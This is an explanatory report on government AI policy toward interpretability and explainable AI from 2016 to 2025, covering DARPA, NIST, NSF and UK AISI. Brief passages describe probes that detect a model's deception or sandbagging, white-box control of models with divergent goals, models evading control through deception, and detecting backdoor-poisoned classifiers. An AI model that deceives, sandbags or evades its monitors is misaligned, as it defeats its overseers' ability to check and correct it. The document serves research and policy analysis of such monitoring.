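# Interpretability as a named priority in government AI policy, 2023–2025

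## What do governments mean by interpretability, and when does a document make it a priority?

Interpretability is research into how an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces its outputs. The question arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing the systems' rules by hand. Developers start with a neural network, a large web of simple calculations, and adjust its weights (often billions of numbers) until it produces the right outputs. This gives them a working system but not an explanation of why it works. Between 2023 and 2025, governments began to name interpretability in plans, institute agendas and funding calls. The most prominent case is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which includes the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs".

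Governments differ in what they mean by interpretability. DARPA, the US defence research agency, runs a research programme that grew out of the plan. The programme's 2026 guide, *AI Forge*, defines interpretability as the science of enabling people to understand how AI systems behave, what they decide and what effects they have. DARPA has in mind military personnel who must decide whether to rely on a system. The guide also counts methods that don't look inside the model, since one of its research challenges is to find the cause of a failure without access to the model's internals.

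*Why we're working on white box control*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), introduces a team that monitors or alters what happens inside a neural network to prevent harm from models whose goals may differ from ours. UK AISI calls this work an application of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to find out how AI models work internally. The institute classes reading a model's answers or written reasoning as a black-box measure, separate from white-box work. DARPA would count some of that reading as interpretability.

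So government funding for "interpretability" can go to better logs of what a system did. That research may be useful, but it is different from finding out what the network computes, and anyone who counts official commitments has to know which of the two each commitment covers.

### Explaining a decision and opening the model

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods, prominent from about 2016, for giving users reasons for a model's individual decisions. If a bank's system rejects a loan application, for example, the explanation might be that the size of the applicant's debts weighed most, or that the system would have approved the loan if those debts had been smaller by a certain amount. XAI methods can often produce such explanations by changing the inputs and observing the output, without examining the model's internal workings.

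*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, proposed four conditions for explainable AI. The system must give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, the intended audience must be able to understand them, they must correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and the system must operate only where its designers meant it to and when it is sufficiently confident. The third condition most clearly separates XAI from interpretability, the stricter idea. Without it, a system could meet the first two conditions by giving the loan applicant a clear explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its decision. The report also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can make the right decision about a loan and explain it wrongly.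 It acknowledges that the conditions can conflict, because a faithful account in full detail may be useless to the applicant, while a short one she can follow will leave things out.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the internal computations of a trained neural network. A typical question is how a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, correctly adds 27 and 48. It may have stored the sum from its training text, or it may carry out something like addition, in which case researchers would want to know which parts of the network handle the carried digit. Asking the model will not settle this, because it will describe the method taught in schools whatever it actually did. The AI Security Institute gives this kind of gap as a reason for working on internals, since the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect the process behind its answer.

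Researchers who study the inside of a model work with its weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and its activations, the values that pass through the network as it processes a particular input. White-box methods use weights, activations, or both, while black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. Two white-box tools come up repeatedly in official documents.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as deception or deliberately doing badly on a test. To build one for deception, researchers collect runs in which they know whether the model was deceptive, for instance because they told it to deceive in half of them. They record the activations at some layer of the network and fit a dividing line between the two groups. The most common version computes w · h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are the fitted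 numbers, and classifies a result above zero as deceptive. Researchers classify a new run by computing the same sum. Because a probe learns whatever separates the two groups, it may detect some accident of how the researchers wrote the examples instead of deception.

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many features, each meant to stand for one concept. A researcher can use it to study which concepts are active while the model reads an email, without choosing the concepts in advance as a probe requires. Single units inside a network are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training usually minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ|f|,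 where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the error in the rebuilt activations ĥ, Σ|f| is the total strength of the features f, and λ sets the balance between them. The researcher might then find that one feature is active whenever the text concerns passwords, but the label "passwords" is her own judgement from looking at the texts that activate it.

### Five levels of recognition

The word "interpretability" appears in official texts of very different weight. This report distinguishes them using five levels of recognition, a scale that no government uses.

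| Level | What the passage must contain |
|---|---|
| Mention | The word, as a desirable property or a topic, with nobody committed to pursuing it |
| Stated aim | A declaration that the government wants progress on interpretability |
| Assigned task | A named body and something for it to do |
| Funded programme or staffed team | Money that researchers can apply for or have received, or staff who do the work |
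| Legal duty | A binding rule that obliges an agency or a company to act |

Each passage gets its own level, because one document can mention interpretability in passing on one page and contain an instruction on another. A passage gets the highest level its own words support on the day of publication, so a programme launched a year later does not raise the level of the sentence that called for it. If the wording is ambiguous, the passage gets the lower level.

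This report counts interpretability as a named priority when a government document states it as an aim or makes a stronger commitment, such as funding. A stricter definition could reasonably require funding, since a government can state an aim with little effort. But that would leave out the date when a government first decided it wanted this research, which helps show how quickly governments react to a new field. It seems better to record both the stated aim and any funding.

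NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. NIST advises organisations to balance the seven, notes that they rarely all apply in one setting, and warns that interpretability may reduce privacy or predictive accuracy. It also gives some practical advice, such as telling users why a system made a particular prediction. But the chapter mentions interpretability without making it a priority, because NIST neither commits to making AI systems more interpretable nor asks another agency to do so.

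The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, goes further by calling for a technology development programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA is to lead it, together with the US science funding agency NSF and a testing centre at NIST. This counts as an assigned task because the passage names a lead agency, two partners and a programme to launch. It ranks no higher because it has no budget or deadline. A line just below would give interpretability priority in the next national research strategy, but it names no agency, so it counts only as a stated aim.

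The instruction did not oblige anyone to act. It appears under "Recommended Policy Actions", and *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, stresses that the plan's key proposals "are just that — proposals". The president signed three executive orders alongside the plan to put parts of it into effect, but they dealt with permits for data centres, exports of American technology and ideological bias in the models that government buys. An assigned task like this one should therefore rank well below a legal duty. It still ranks above a stated aim because it names who should act, so Congress and the press know whom to ask about it afterwards.

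The upper levels need evidence from outside the planning documents. UK AISI's White Box Control Team, which has its own staff, and AI Forge, which invites university groups to propose projects, belong on the same level. The clearest examples of a legal duty come from explainable AI (XAI). Phillips and colleagues cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the European Union's data protection regulation among the laws behind the demand for explanations, since they require those who make certain decisions, including automated ones, to give information about the reasoning. These laws apply to lenders and others who make decisions about people, but they don't require anyone to study the inside of a neural network, so they count for explainable AI but not for interpretability in the stricter sense.

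### Why a search for the word misleads

It would be convenient to search official documents for "interpretability" and grade the hits. The search goes wrong in both directions.

Searching for the word "interpretability" finds too many documents, because some officials use it for explanations to users. The clearest example is NIST's 2023 chapter, where the definitions are roughly the opposite of researchers' usage. For NIST, explainability concerns "the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", while interpretability concerns what an output means given the system's purpose. NIST associates explainability with the question "how" and interpretability with "why". Research on the inner workings of neural networks is therefore closer to NIST's explainability, and the reasons in a bank's refusal letter are closer to its interpretability. So the chapter's use of "interpretability" is not evidence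 of early government interest in the inner workings of models.

A search for the word "interpretability" also misses relevant work. DARPA's guide has a separate part on AI control, meaning techniques that keep a system to what people intend. That part lists representation engineering, which shapes a model through its internal representations, and activation steering, which changes the activations while the model runs to push its behaviour in one direction. Both techniques work on model internals, but DARPA does not call them interpretability where it describes them. UK AISI counts feature steering, a closely related technique, among its white-box methods and so as applied mechanistic interpretability. Searching an organisation chart for "interpretability" would also miss UK AISI's White Box Control Team. The safer test is whether researchers use the model's activations or weights and whether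 they want to know how it came to its output.

A search for "AI interpretability" may also miss American documents written since late September 2026, when President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The new term covers the same technologies for now, because the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The order also leaves statutory documents unchanged and gives officials 60 days to develop a possible new definition. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. Agencies have already begun to comply with the order. NSF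 describes itself as a major funder of "SI research" on a page now called *Super Intelligence*, and NIST last changed its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September 2026.

### The agencies and their names

Several of the bodies involved have changed their names as well, some of them more than once.

- DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is what Breaking Defense calls the Pentagon's unit for high-risk, high-payoff research; its parent department appears as the Department of Defense in the Action Plan and as the Department of War in DARPA's guide of 2026.
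- NSF, the National Science Foundation, funds research at American universities and has kept its name.
- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US standards and measurement institute and belongs to the Department of Commerce.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the government's AI testing centre within NIST. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, took its second name in June 2025, when NIST (2025) announced the change, and became CAISSI in autumn 2026.
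- UK AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025, with the same initials.
- OSTP, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, is the White House science office, and its director, Michael Kratsios, was one of the Action Plan's three authors.

Until 2025, "AI Safety Institute" could mean a British body or an American one. NIST also ran a separate AI Safety Consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that advised on measurement. The consortium changed its name in 2026 to the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Readers can easily mistake this for a change at CAISI.

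NIST now calls CAISI the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's page of that name lists six tasks for the centre, including voluntary agreements with developers, tests for cyber and biological risks, and assessments of foreign systems. The list does not mention interpretability, although the White House had named the centre as a partner in the programme meant to advance it.

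## How did governments take up explainable AI between 2016 and 2021?

Governments took up explainable AI (XAI) in 2016 for two reasons. European legislators held that people should be able to find out how a machine reached a decision about them, while the US military wanted its personnel to know when to rely on a machine's recommendation. The European Union (EU) acted through a data protection law in April 2016, and DARPA opened a research programme four months later. Other governments had added mostly statements of principle by 2021.

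### A legal duty in Europe, April 2016

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, but people can still contest a decision made under the contract or consent exception and ask for a human to review it. Articles 13 to 15 also require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". This requirement is a legal duty, the highest of the five levels of recognition.

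Scholars soon disagreed about whether the regulation gives people a right to an explanation of their own case. A lender whose software turns down an applicant could tell her in general terms that it scores income, debts and payment history, or it could tell her why her application failed. Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the law would effectively create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right exists. They pointed out that the regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. The European Parliament had proposed putting it in the binding text, but the legislators left it out. Some of the duties to inform also apply when an organisation collects the data, before there is any decision to explain.

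Selbst and Powles replied the same year that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that she needs it to use her other rights. She can hardly contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. This seems the stronger argument, and the EU's Court of Justice largely accepted it in February 2025. An automated credit check had kept an Austrian customer from getting a mobile phone contract at €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company might only need to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result, which black-box methods can often show.

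### DARPA's call for proposals, August 2016

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software toolkit. It published the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016, offering contracts for four years of research.

DARPA took up explainable AI because it expected soldiers and analysts to soon work with systems that could not explain their outputs. In one of its examples, an intelligence analyst uses software that picks out activity for further investigation. The software often raises false alarms, and its accuracy can drift as the world changes, so the analyst has to decide which recommendations to investigate. In the other, a test operator must judge how to use a new autonomous system, such as a drone, in future missions. Good test results don't settle this, because conditions in the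 field often differ from the ones the designers planned for.

Another reason for interest in explainable AI was to get AI into use at all. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, a budget document of February 2018, stated that developers, users and senior leaders must feel confident enough to deploy such systems. This gives the military a reason to want explanations even where nobody has a right to one. The risk is that explanations could make people confident in a system that doesn't deserve it.

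DARPA attributed AI's lack of explainability to the methods that had made it successful. Early AI systems reasoned with symbols and rules that people could more or less read. A medical program, for example, could list the rules that led to its diagnosis, and researchers built explanations from such traces. But these systems were expensive and couldn't handle the complexity of the real world. Machine learning worked better because the computer built its own internal representations, which people cannot easily read. DARPA therefore saw a tension between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning tended to be the most accurate method and the least explainable, while decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were easy to follow but less accurate.

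The agency suggested three ways around this and invited others:

- Deep explanation changes how developers build or train a neural network, so that it learns features people can understand or produces explanations along with its answers.
- Interpretable models replace the network with a method that people can follow from the start, such as a short list of rules.
- Model induction treats the system as a black box, tries many inputs and fits a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

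Model induction is the most widely applicable approach because it works on almost any system, but it produces only an approximation. The simpler model may match the original on most inputs and still give the wrong reason for a particular decision. Only deep explanation comes close to what researchers now call interpretability, but even there DARPA wanted networks that were easier to explain more than it wanted an account of what existing networks compute.

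The White House's science council published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* two months later, in October 2016. Its chapter on safety and security called for research on explainability and transparency, and gave the example of doctors, who need reasons to justify a diagnosis. It concluded that researchers must develop systems that can explain their results to users. This was only a stated aim, since the plan provided no funding and left agencies to set their own research agendas. Even so, it treated explainability as part of safety almost nine years before the Action Plan grouped interpretability with AI control.

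### Eleven teams and their money, from 2017

DARPA launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017. In 2019, Aha and David Gunning, the manager who had written to bidders in 2016, described its progress in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Eleven teams built explainable systems, five for data analysis, three for autonomous systems and three for both. A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

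DARPA spent $11.1 million on the XAI programme in fiscal year 2017. Its March 2019 budget book lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. The 2019 figure was below the $22 million DARPA had requested a year earlier. The total was about $47 million over three years, or about $73 million with the 2020 request, not counting the programme's final year. DARPA also started Assured Autonomy, which it called an outgrowth of XAI. That programme sought guarantees that a learning system would stay within safe limits. An operator could rely on such guarantees without understanding the system's reasons.

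### Did DARPA pay for work inside neural networks?

DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" when it named the programme. According to Gunning and Aha, it did so because it wanted to make AI understandable to people through effective explanations and was interested in the psychology of explanation. They also thought that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation for a user.

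Yet at least three of the eleven teams worked on the insides of networks. Raytheon BBN Technologies, whose partners included MIT, matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons were active, the system could give the wheels and handlebars as its reason for classifying an object as a bicycle. Charles River Analytics searched a network's internal representation for concepts that users had defined, then included or removed each one and measured the effect on the network's output. Interpretability researchers today similarly look for a concept in a model's activations and then intervene to see whether the model uses it.

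Researchers at Oregon State University trained a second neural network, which produced a small set of features that captured the logic of the decisions made by the first. The features had no meaning to people at first, so experts studied them and attached descriptions to them. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders have a similar labelling job, although this similarity does not show that one method led to the other.

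The clearest link to the later field is work at MIT. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues posted *Network Dissection* in April 2017. Their method takes a single unit in an image network, finds the regions of many pictures to which it responds most strongly, and measures how far those regions overlap with objects that people have outlined. A unit whose regions mostly cover lamps counts as a lamp detector. DARPA's XAI programme had not yet started, and Gunning and Aha credited the idea of matching units to objects to a 2015 paper by Zhou and colleagues. But the follow-up, *GAN Dissection* (2018), which studied networks that generate pictures, acknowledged support from the XAI programme, among other funders. When the researchers switched off the units for trees, trees disappeared from the generated scenes.

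The programme was therefore one source of today's interpretability research. It helped to pay for some of the work on individual units, which had already begun, and Bau went on to study how language models store facts. Other teams in the programme worked on different methods. Rutgers University explained decisions by showing users well-chosen training examples, and Texas A&M University trained simple models to mimic complex ones. Only part of the budget was early funding for interpretability, and the published figures do not show how much went to each team.

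### Principles without money, 2019

By 2019, large companies had begun to release explainability toolkits, and governments were writing general principles for AI. That April, the European Commission's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. One of the seven requirements is transparency, which includes explainability, meaning that people can understand and trace a system's decisions. The group wanted a suitable explanation to be available whenever a system significantly affects someone's life. When nobody can explain a black-box system's output, the group proposed other measures, such as records that let an auditor trace what happened.

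The guidelines are not binding, and the expert group did not speak for the Commission. But the Commission endorsed the seven requirements the same month, which made explainability a stated aim of the EU's executive. The experts also mentioned a reason for research that has little to do with the people affected. Small changes to an image can make a neural network mistake a school bus for an ostrich, and they thought XAI research could help developers build more reliable systems.

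In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its principles on AI. Forty-two countries signed up, including the United States. The principle on "transparency and explainability" asks those who build and run AI systems to let affected people understand an outcome, and to give those harmed enough plain information to challenge it. This is close to the European idea that an explanation lets people contest a decision. The OECD text is also a stated aim, since the governments recommended that countries promote and implement the principles but set no budget or legal duty.

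These texts spread the idea to many more countries than DARPA's programme could. But they are weak evidence of commitment, because a government could sign them without funding research or changing any law. They also gave no way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### Tests on users, and the results of 2021

DARPA tried to find out whether AI explanations help people. Gunning and Aha considered this the real test of explainability, though they thought automatic measurement would be convenient. DARPA told bidders in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the test user would know the subject but not machine learning.

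Suppose an analyst has to find video clips of trucks being loaded, using a system that flags likely clips. The evaluators planned four versions of such a test. The analyst would use the system without explanations, with an explanation for every recommendation, and with parts of the explanations removed to see which parts matter. She would also use a modern system that was never designed to explain itself, because the explainable system may be less accurate, and an analyst might do better with a stronger system that gives no reasons.

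Researchers then asked users whether the explanation was clear and useful, and tested how well they understood the system, for instance by asking them to predict its next decision. They also measured how well users did the task, and whether users trusted the system when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong. DARPA also wanted users to be able to correct the system's mistakes, but it acknowledged from the start that most methods of the time could not support this.

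An explanation can do better on one of these measures than on another. In a study by Rutgers and GE Healthcare, radiologists saw examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm recognises a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's output than at predicting the condition. That is a success if the aim is to understand the system, but a doctor also needs to know whether the system is right about the patient.

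Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation of July 2021 by Matt Turek of DARPA, put the number of people in the programme's user studies at about 12,700. He published a retrospective on the programme the same year with Gunning and two colleagues. The main findings in the presentation were these:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need the help.
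- They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of understanding an explanation could make users perform worse.
- Measurements of the same thing could change over time.
- Letting users give the system advice increased trust well beyond what explanations did alone.

The finding about wrong decisions is the most useful to the military, since it suggests that explanations can help an analyst catch errors. The preference for explanations is much weaker evidence that they help, because people may like an explanation that does not improve their decisions.

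There are reasons for caution about the rest. About 10,800 of the participants, or 85 per cent, worked through the studies unsupervised, for example on Amazon's crowd-work site. Many were probably not the subject experts DARPA had described to bidders. Turek cited the evaluators' report on the programme's first phase. Each team chose its own test problems in that phase, so the findings do not show which team's method worked best. Turek gave no figures for how much explanations helped.

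Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) at Charles River Analytics also concluded from their own work that explanations have to fit the situation closely, which makes it harder to turn the programme's results into a general tool. They wrote that the programme's fundamental goal was to "open the black box" without losing performance, a much more ambitious aim than the help for end users that DARPA had asked for in 2016.

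Some of the benefits went to developers. A technique from the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture, and used the result to correct the classifier's first prediction. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on bird species and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used an XAI tool to look for "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has tampered with during training so that a hidden trigger, such as a coloured patch in an image, makes them give the wrong answer. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated detectors. This use is closer to what governments now want from interpretability, since the aim is to find a fault that ordinary testing would miss.

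NIST published the final version of its four principles of explainable AI in September 2021, after a draft in August 2020. NIST's own researchers wrote the report, but it establishes no programme and binds nobody, so it counts as a stated aim. Phillips and colleagues also reviewed psychological research on how well people meet the same standard. They found that people's accounts of their own decisions are often unreliable, because people tend to give reasons that sound sensible but did not drive the choice. A loan officer may therefore explain a refusal no more faithfully than the software does, so human review may not supply the missing explanation.

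## Where did interpretability appear in United States policy before July 2025?

Several American documents named interpretability between January 2023 and June 2025, but most used the word to mean explanations that help users understand a system. The main exceptions came from the National Science Foundation. In early 2023 it invited proposals for research on the internal workings of trained models, and in 2024 it gave Northeastern University $9 million for a platform that lets outside researchers study large models. The White House first grouped interpretability with technical safety research in October 2024, in a single sentence of a long memorandum.

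### Congress asks for a definition

The term "interpretability" was in US law by January 2021, when the National AI Initiative Act took effect. The act required NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks and to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, with explainability and interpretability listed separately. NIST therefore had a legal duty to define interpretability, but this was much weaker than a duty to do research, since NIST could meet it with one sentence.

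NIST's framework, published in January 2023, defined interpretability as the meaning of a system's output. NIST wanted both interpretability and explainability on the assumption that people perceive AI as risky because they can't make sense of its output or put it in context. For example, a nurse who doesn't know why a hospital program has warned of sepsis may ignore the warning or take it too seriously, and a short description of the reasons would help her. But she may understand the warning even though the program produced it for a bad reason, such as which ward the patient is on. Interpretability as NIST defined it doesn't help much in such cases.

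NIST credited explainability with the more technical benefits, saying that explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor, document and audit. Researchers who study how models work internally hope for much the same benefits.

### The research plan of May 2023

The White House updated its plan for federal AI research four months later, after earlier plans in 2016 and 2019. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) sets out nine strategies meant to coordinate agency spending.

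In its strategy on ethics, law and society, the council acknowledged that explaining and auditing deep learning models are difficult technical problems, but said that users must also be able to "make sense of system behavior in context (i.e., interpretability)". That depends on who needs the explanation and how it is communicated to them. The council pointed to research showing that people overestimate how well others understand them, and concluded that interpretability would require fundamental research into communications. In this sense, interpretability research would include testing how best to word a loan refusal, but not tracing how a model computed the applicant's score.

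Other parts of the plan are closer to the researchers' meaning:

- The council wanted techniques for "explaining and interpreting model outputs" in large models such as GPT-4, the OpenAI model released two months earlier.
- It wanted theoretical work on how generative AI operates and how deep networks build their internal representations. It hoped this would make AI safer to use and lead to networks that need less training data.
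- It wanted more people to be able to analyse very large models, beyond the groups that can afford to build them.
- It wanted standard metrics for interpretability, and listed the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy among the open questions in AI security.

The second item comes close to describing mechanistic interpretability, but the council treated it as theory and did not use the term there. The council also mentioned the existential risk from advanced AI that modifies itself, and systems that learn to meet a numerical target without doing the intended task. It called for more research on these risks but did not suggest looking inside the models to detect them.

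The plan counts as a stated aim because the council wanted progress on interpretability but set aside no money for it. By the definition used here, interpretability was therefore a named priority in the United States from May 2023, more than two years before the AI Action Plan. However, the government mostly wanted users to understand AI systems better.

### An executive order that relied on tests

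President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It was his administration's main instruction to agencies on AI, and it does not mention interpretability or explainability.

Two phrases in the order come close to naming interpretability. Its first principle calls for dealing with the most serious security risks "while navigating AI's opacity and complexity". The order also encourages independent regulators to consider clarifying what they expect of companies' "ability to explain their use of AI models". A bank could probably satisfy such a regulator by explaining what it uses a model for and how it checks the results, without knowing how the model works.

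The White House relied on testing instead. The order defines "AI red-teaming" as a structured effort to find flaws in a system, often by people who deliberately try to make it misbehave. Companies developing the most powerful models had to report their training runs, their protections for the model weights, and their red-team results to the government. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Until NIST issued guidance, companies also had to report any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop or could copy itself.

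The order's definition of a dangerous model includes one that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model that deceives people might also behave well during testing. This is a large part of why researchers want to examine activations as well as answers, but the order didn't ask anyone to do that. It treated weights mainly as something to protect from theft or as a possible danger if published. It did ask the Commerce Department to consult on the benefits of open weights, including for safety research. Interpretability researchers outside the companies mostly depend on open weights.

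President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to NIST's page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The rescission had little direct effect on interpretability, because the order did not call for any interpretability work.

### The institute, the profile and the memorandum of 2024

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to support its work under the order. In May 2024 the department published the institute's strategic vision, which Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) described as a guide to establishing metrics and standards for AI testing. The institute's three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support the organisations and communities working on AI safety. Interpretability could fit under the first goal, but it is not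 named in any of them.

The order had also given NIST 270 days to write a companion to its risk management framework that covered generative AI. NIST published it in July 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. The profile warns that a language model may invent the reasoning or sources it gives for an answer, which could lead people to trust the answer too much. It also suggests methods for explaining a model's results. Some need only inputs and outputs, such as changing a prompt and comparing the answers. Others need access to the model's internals, such as calculating how strongly each word of the input influenced the output. The profile was practical advice that companies could ignore, so it counts here only as a mention of interpretability.

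The executive order had asked for a draft of the National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. In the memorandum, which went further than the order, Biden told several agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy and NSF, to prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness. They were to work with companies and universities, and this work "may include research on interpretability". The same sentence also lists formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification, privacy technologies, and research on how people interact with AI.

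I grade this as a stated aim. The memorandum names agencies, which might suggest an assigned task, but its instruction covers safety research in general. The Energy Department could have complied by funding only work on formal methods. The memorandum doesn't define interpretability, but its purpose was faster progress on AI safety, so the word more naturally refers to a field of technical research than to the wording of explanations for users.

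### What Congress heard

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He included interpretability among the research Anthropic had done, and described it as the science of trying to understand why AI systems behave as they do. In his opening statement he called it "AI interpretability", but he almost certainly meant mechanistic interpretability, because Anthropic had a team working on it.

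Congress had heard of the field by July 2023, but an earlier witness could have used its full name in the written answers or attachments that are also part of a hearing's record.

Amodei's main recommendations to the senators were to secure the AI supply chain, set up testing and auditing of powerful new models, and fund research on how to measure AI systems. They did not include funding for interpretability, which he presented as something Anthropic was doing. The White House took a similar approach in its executive order three months later.

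Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed meetings on AI, the AI Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. The organisers published the participants' written statements. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell took part in the forum on the most serious risks. The statements can show what senators had been told, but they are not committee testimony and represent the views of the participants, not of Congress.

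The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a non-binding "roadmap" for AI policy. They supported spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. The roadmap listed transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security as research topics for trustworthy AI, but not interpretability. Ten months after Amodei's testimony, the senators who had consulted most widely on AI were still using the older term "explainability".

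### NSF pays for work inside models

NSF had already taken up the researchers' idea of interpretability in early 2023, when it opened a funding programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The partners planned to spend up to $20 million. The call for proposals stated that safety may sometimes require new methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models", to find behaviour that black-box testing would miss.

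This is close to a definition of mechanistic interpretability, and it appears in a US government document that offered funding. It therefore counts as a funded programme, although interpretability was only one of several kinds of work that qualified. Applicants could also propose other work, such as better ways to monitor a system for unusual behaviour or to test it under extreme conditions. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards that November, but the total does not show how much of it paid for work on model internals.

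The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) was a more specific commitment. NSF's $9 million grant to Northeastern University, announced in May 2024, pays for this shared computing service for research on the internals of large language models. It is led by David Bau, whose earlier work on single units in image networks received funding from DARPA's XAI program.

The service exists because large models are too big for most university groups to run. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion weights that anyone could download. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 810 gigabytes. A leading graphics card of the time held 80 gigabytes, so a researcher would need at least eleven of these expensive cards just to load it. Bau's team surveyed published interpretability papers and found that most studied models much weaker than the best openly available ones.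 This is a problem because findings about small models may not hold for large ones.

Paid access to a commercial model doesn't ordinarily solve this, because the service returns text and perhaps some next-word probabilities, but not the activations. NDIF lets a researcher read the activations at any layer of a model it hosts and change them while the model runs.

Suppose she wants to know where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. She runs it on an unfinished sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location and on the same sentence about the Colosseum. Then she copies the activations at one layer from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Rome", the copied activations probably carried the location. She can repeat this at other layers to find where the location first appears. She could also collect activations to train a probe.

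Remote access works through NNsight, a free software library from the same team:

1. The researcher writes a short program on her own computer that specifies which activations she wants to read or replace.
2. NNsight does not carry out these steps immediately. It records them as a graph of operations and sends the graph to NDIF.
3. NDIF already has the model loaded across many graphics cards. It runs the model on her text and performs her operations at the right points in the computation.
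4. It sends back only the results she asked to save.

The researcher doesn't have to download the weights, and several people can use one loaded copy of the model. She can also test her program on a small model on her own computer before running it on a large one. She can write her own operations, so she isn't limited to experiments that the service's designers thought of.

NDIF began a pilot with the 405-billion-weight Llama model in 2024 and invited research groups to apply. The team presented the system the next year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers have since used NNsight to study much larger models than the field usually studied. In 2025, for example, Nikhil Prakash, Bau and colleagues examined how a Llama model with 70 billion weights tracks the beliefs of characters in a short story, including mistaken ones. These results show that the approach works for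 the group that built it, but they are weaker evidence about how many other researchers have benefited.

NDIF's biggest limitation is that it can only host models whose developers publish the weights, which excludes Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Despite the public funding, companies still decided whether outsiders could study the inside of their models. Even so, the grant is the clearest American commitment to interpretability in the researchers' sense before the Action Plan. It also helped more people analyse large models, as the National Science and Technology Council had called for a year earlier.

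### Was the change in the word, the meaning or the money?

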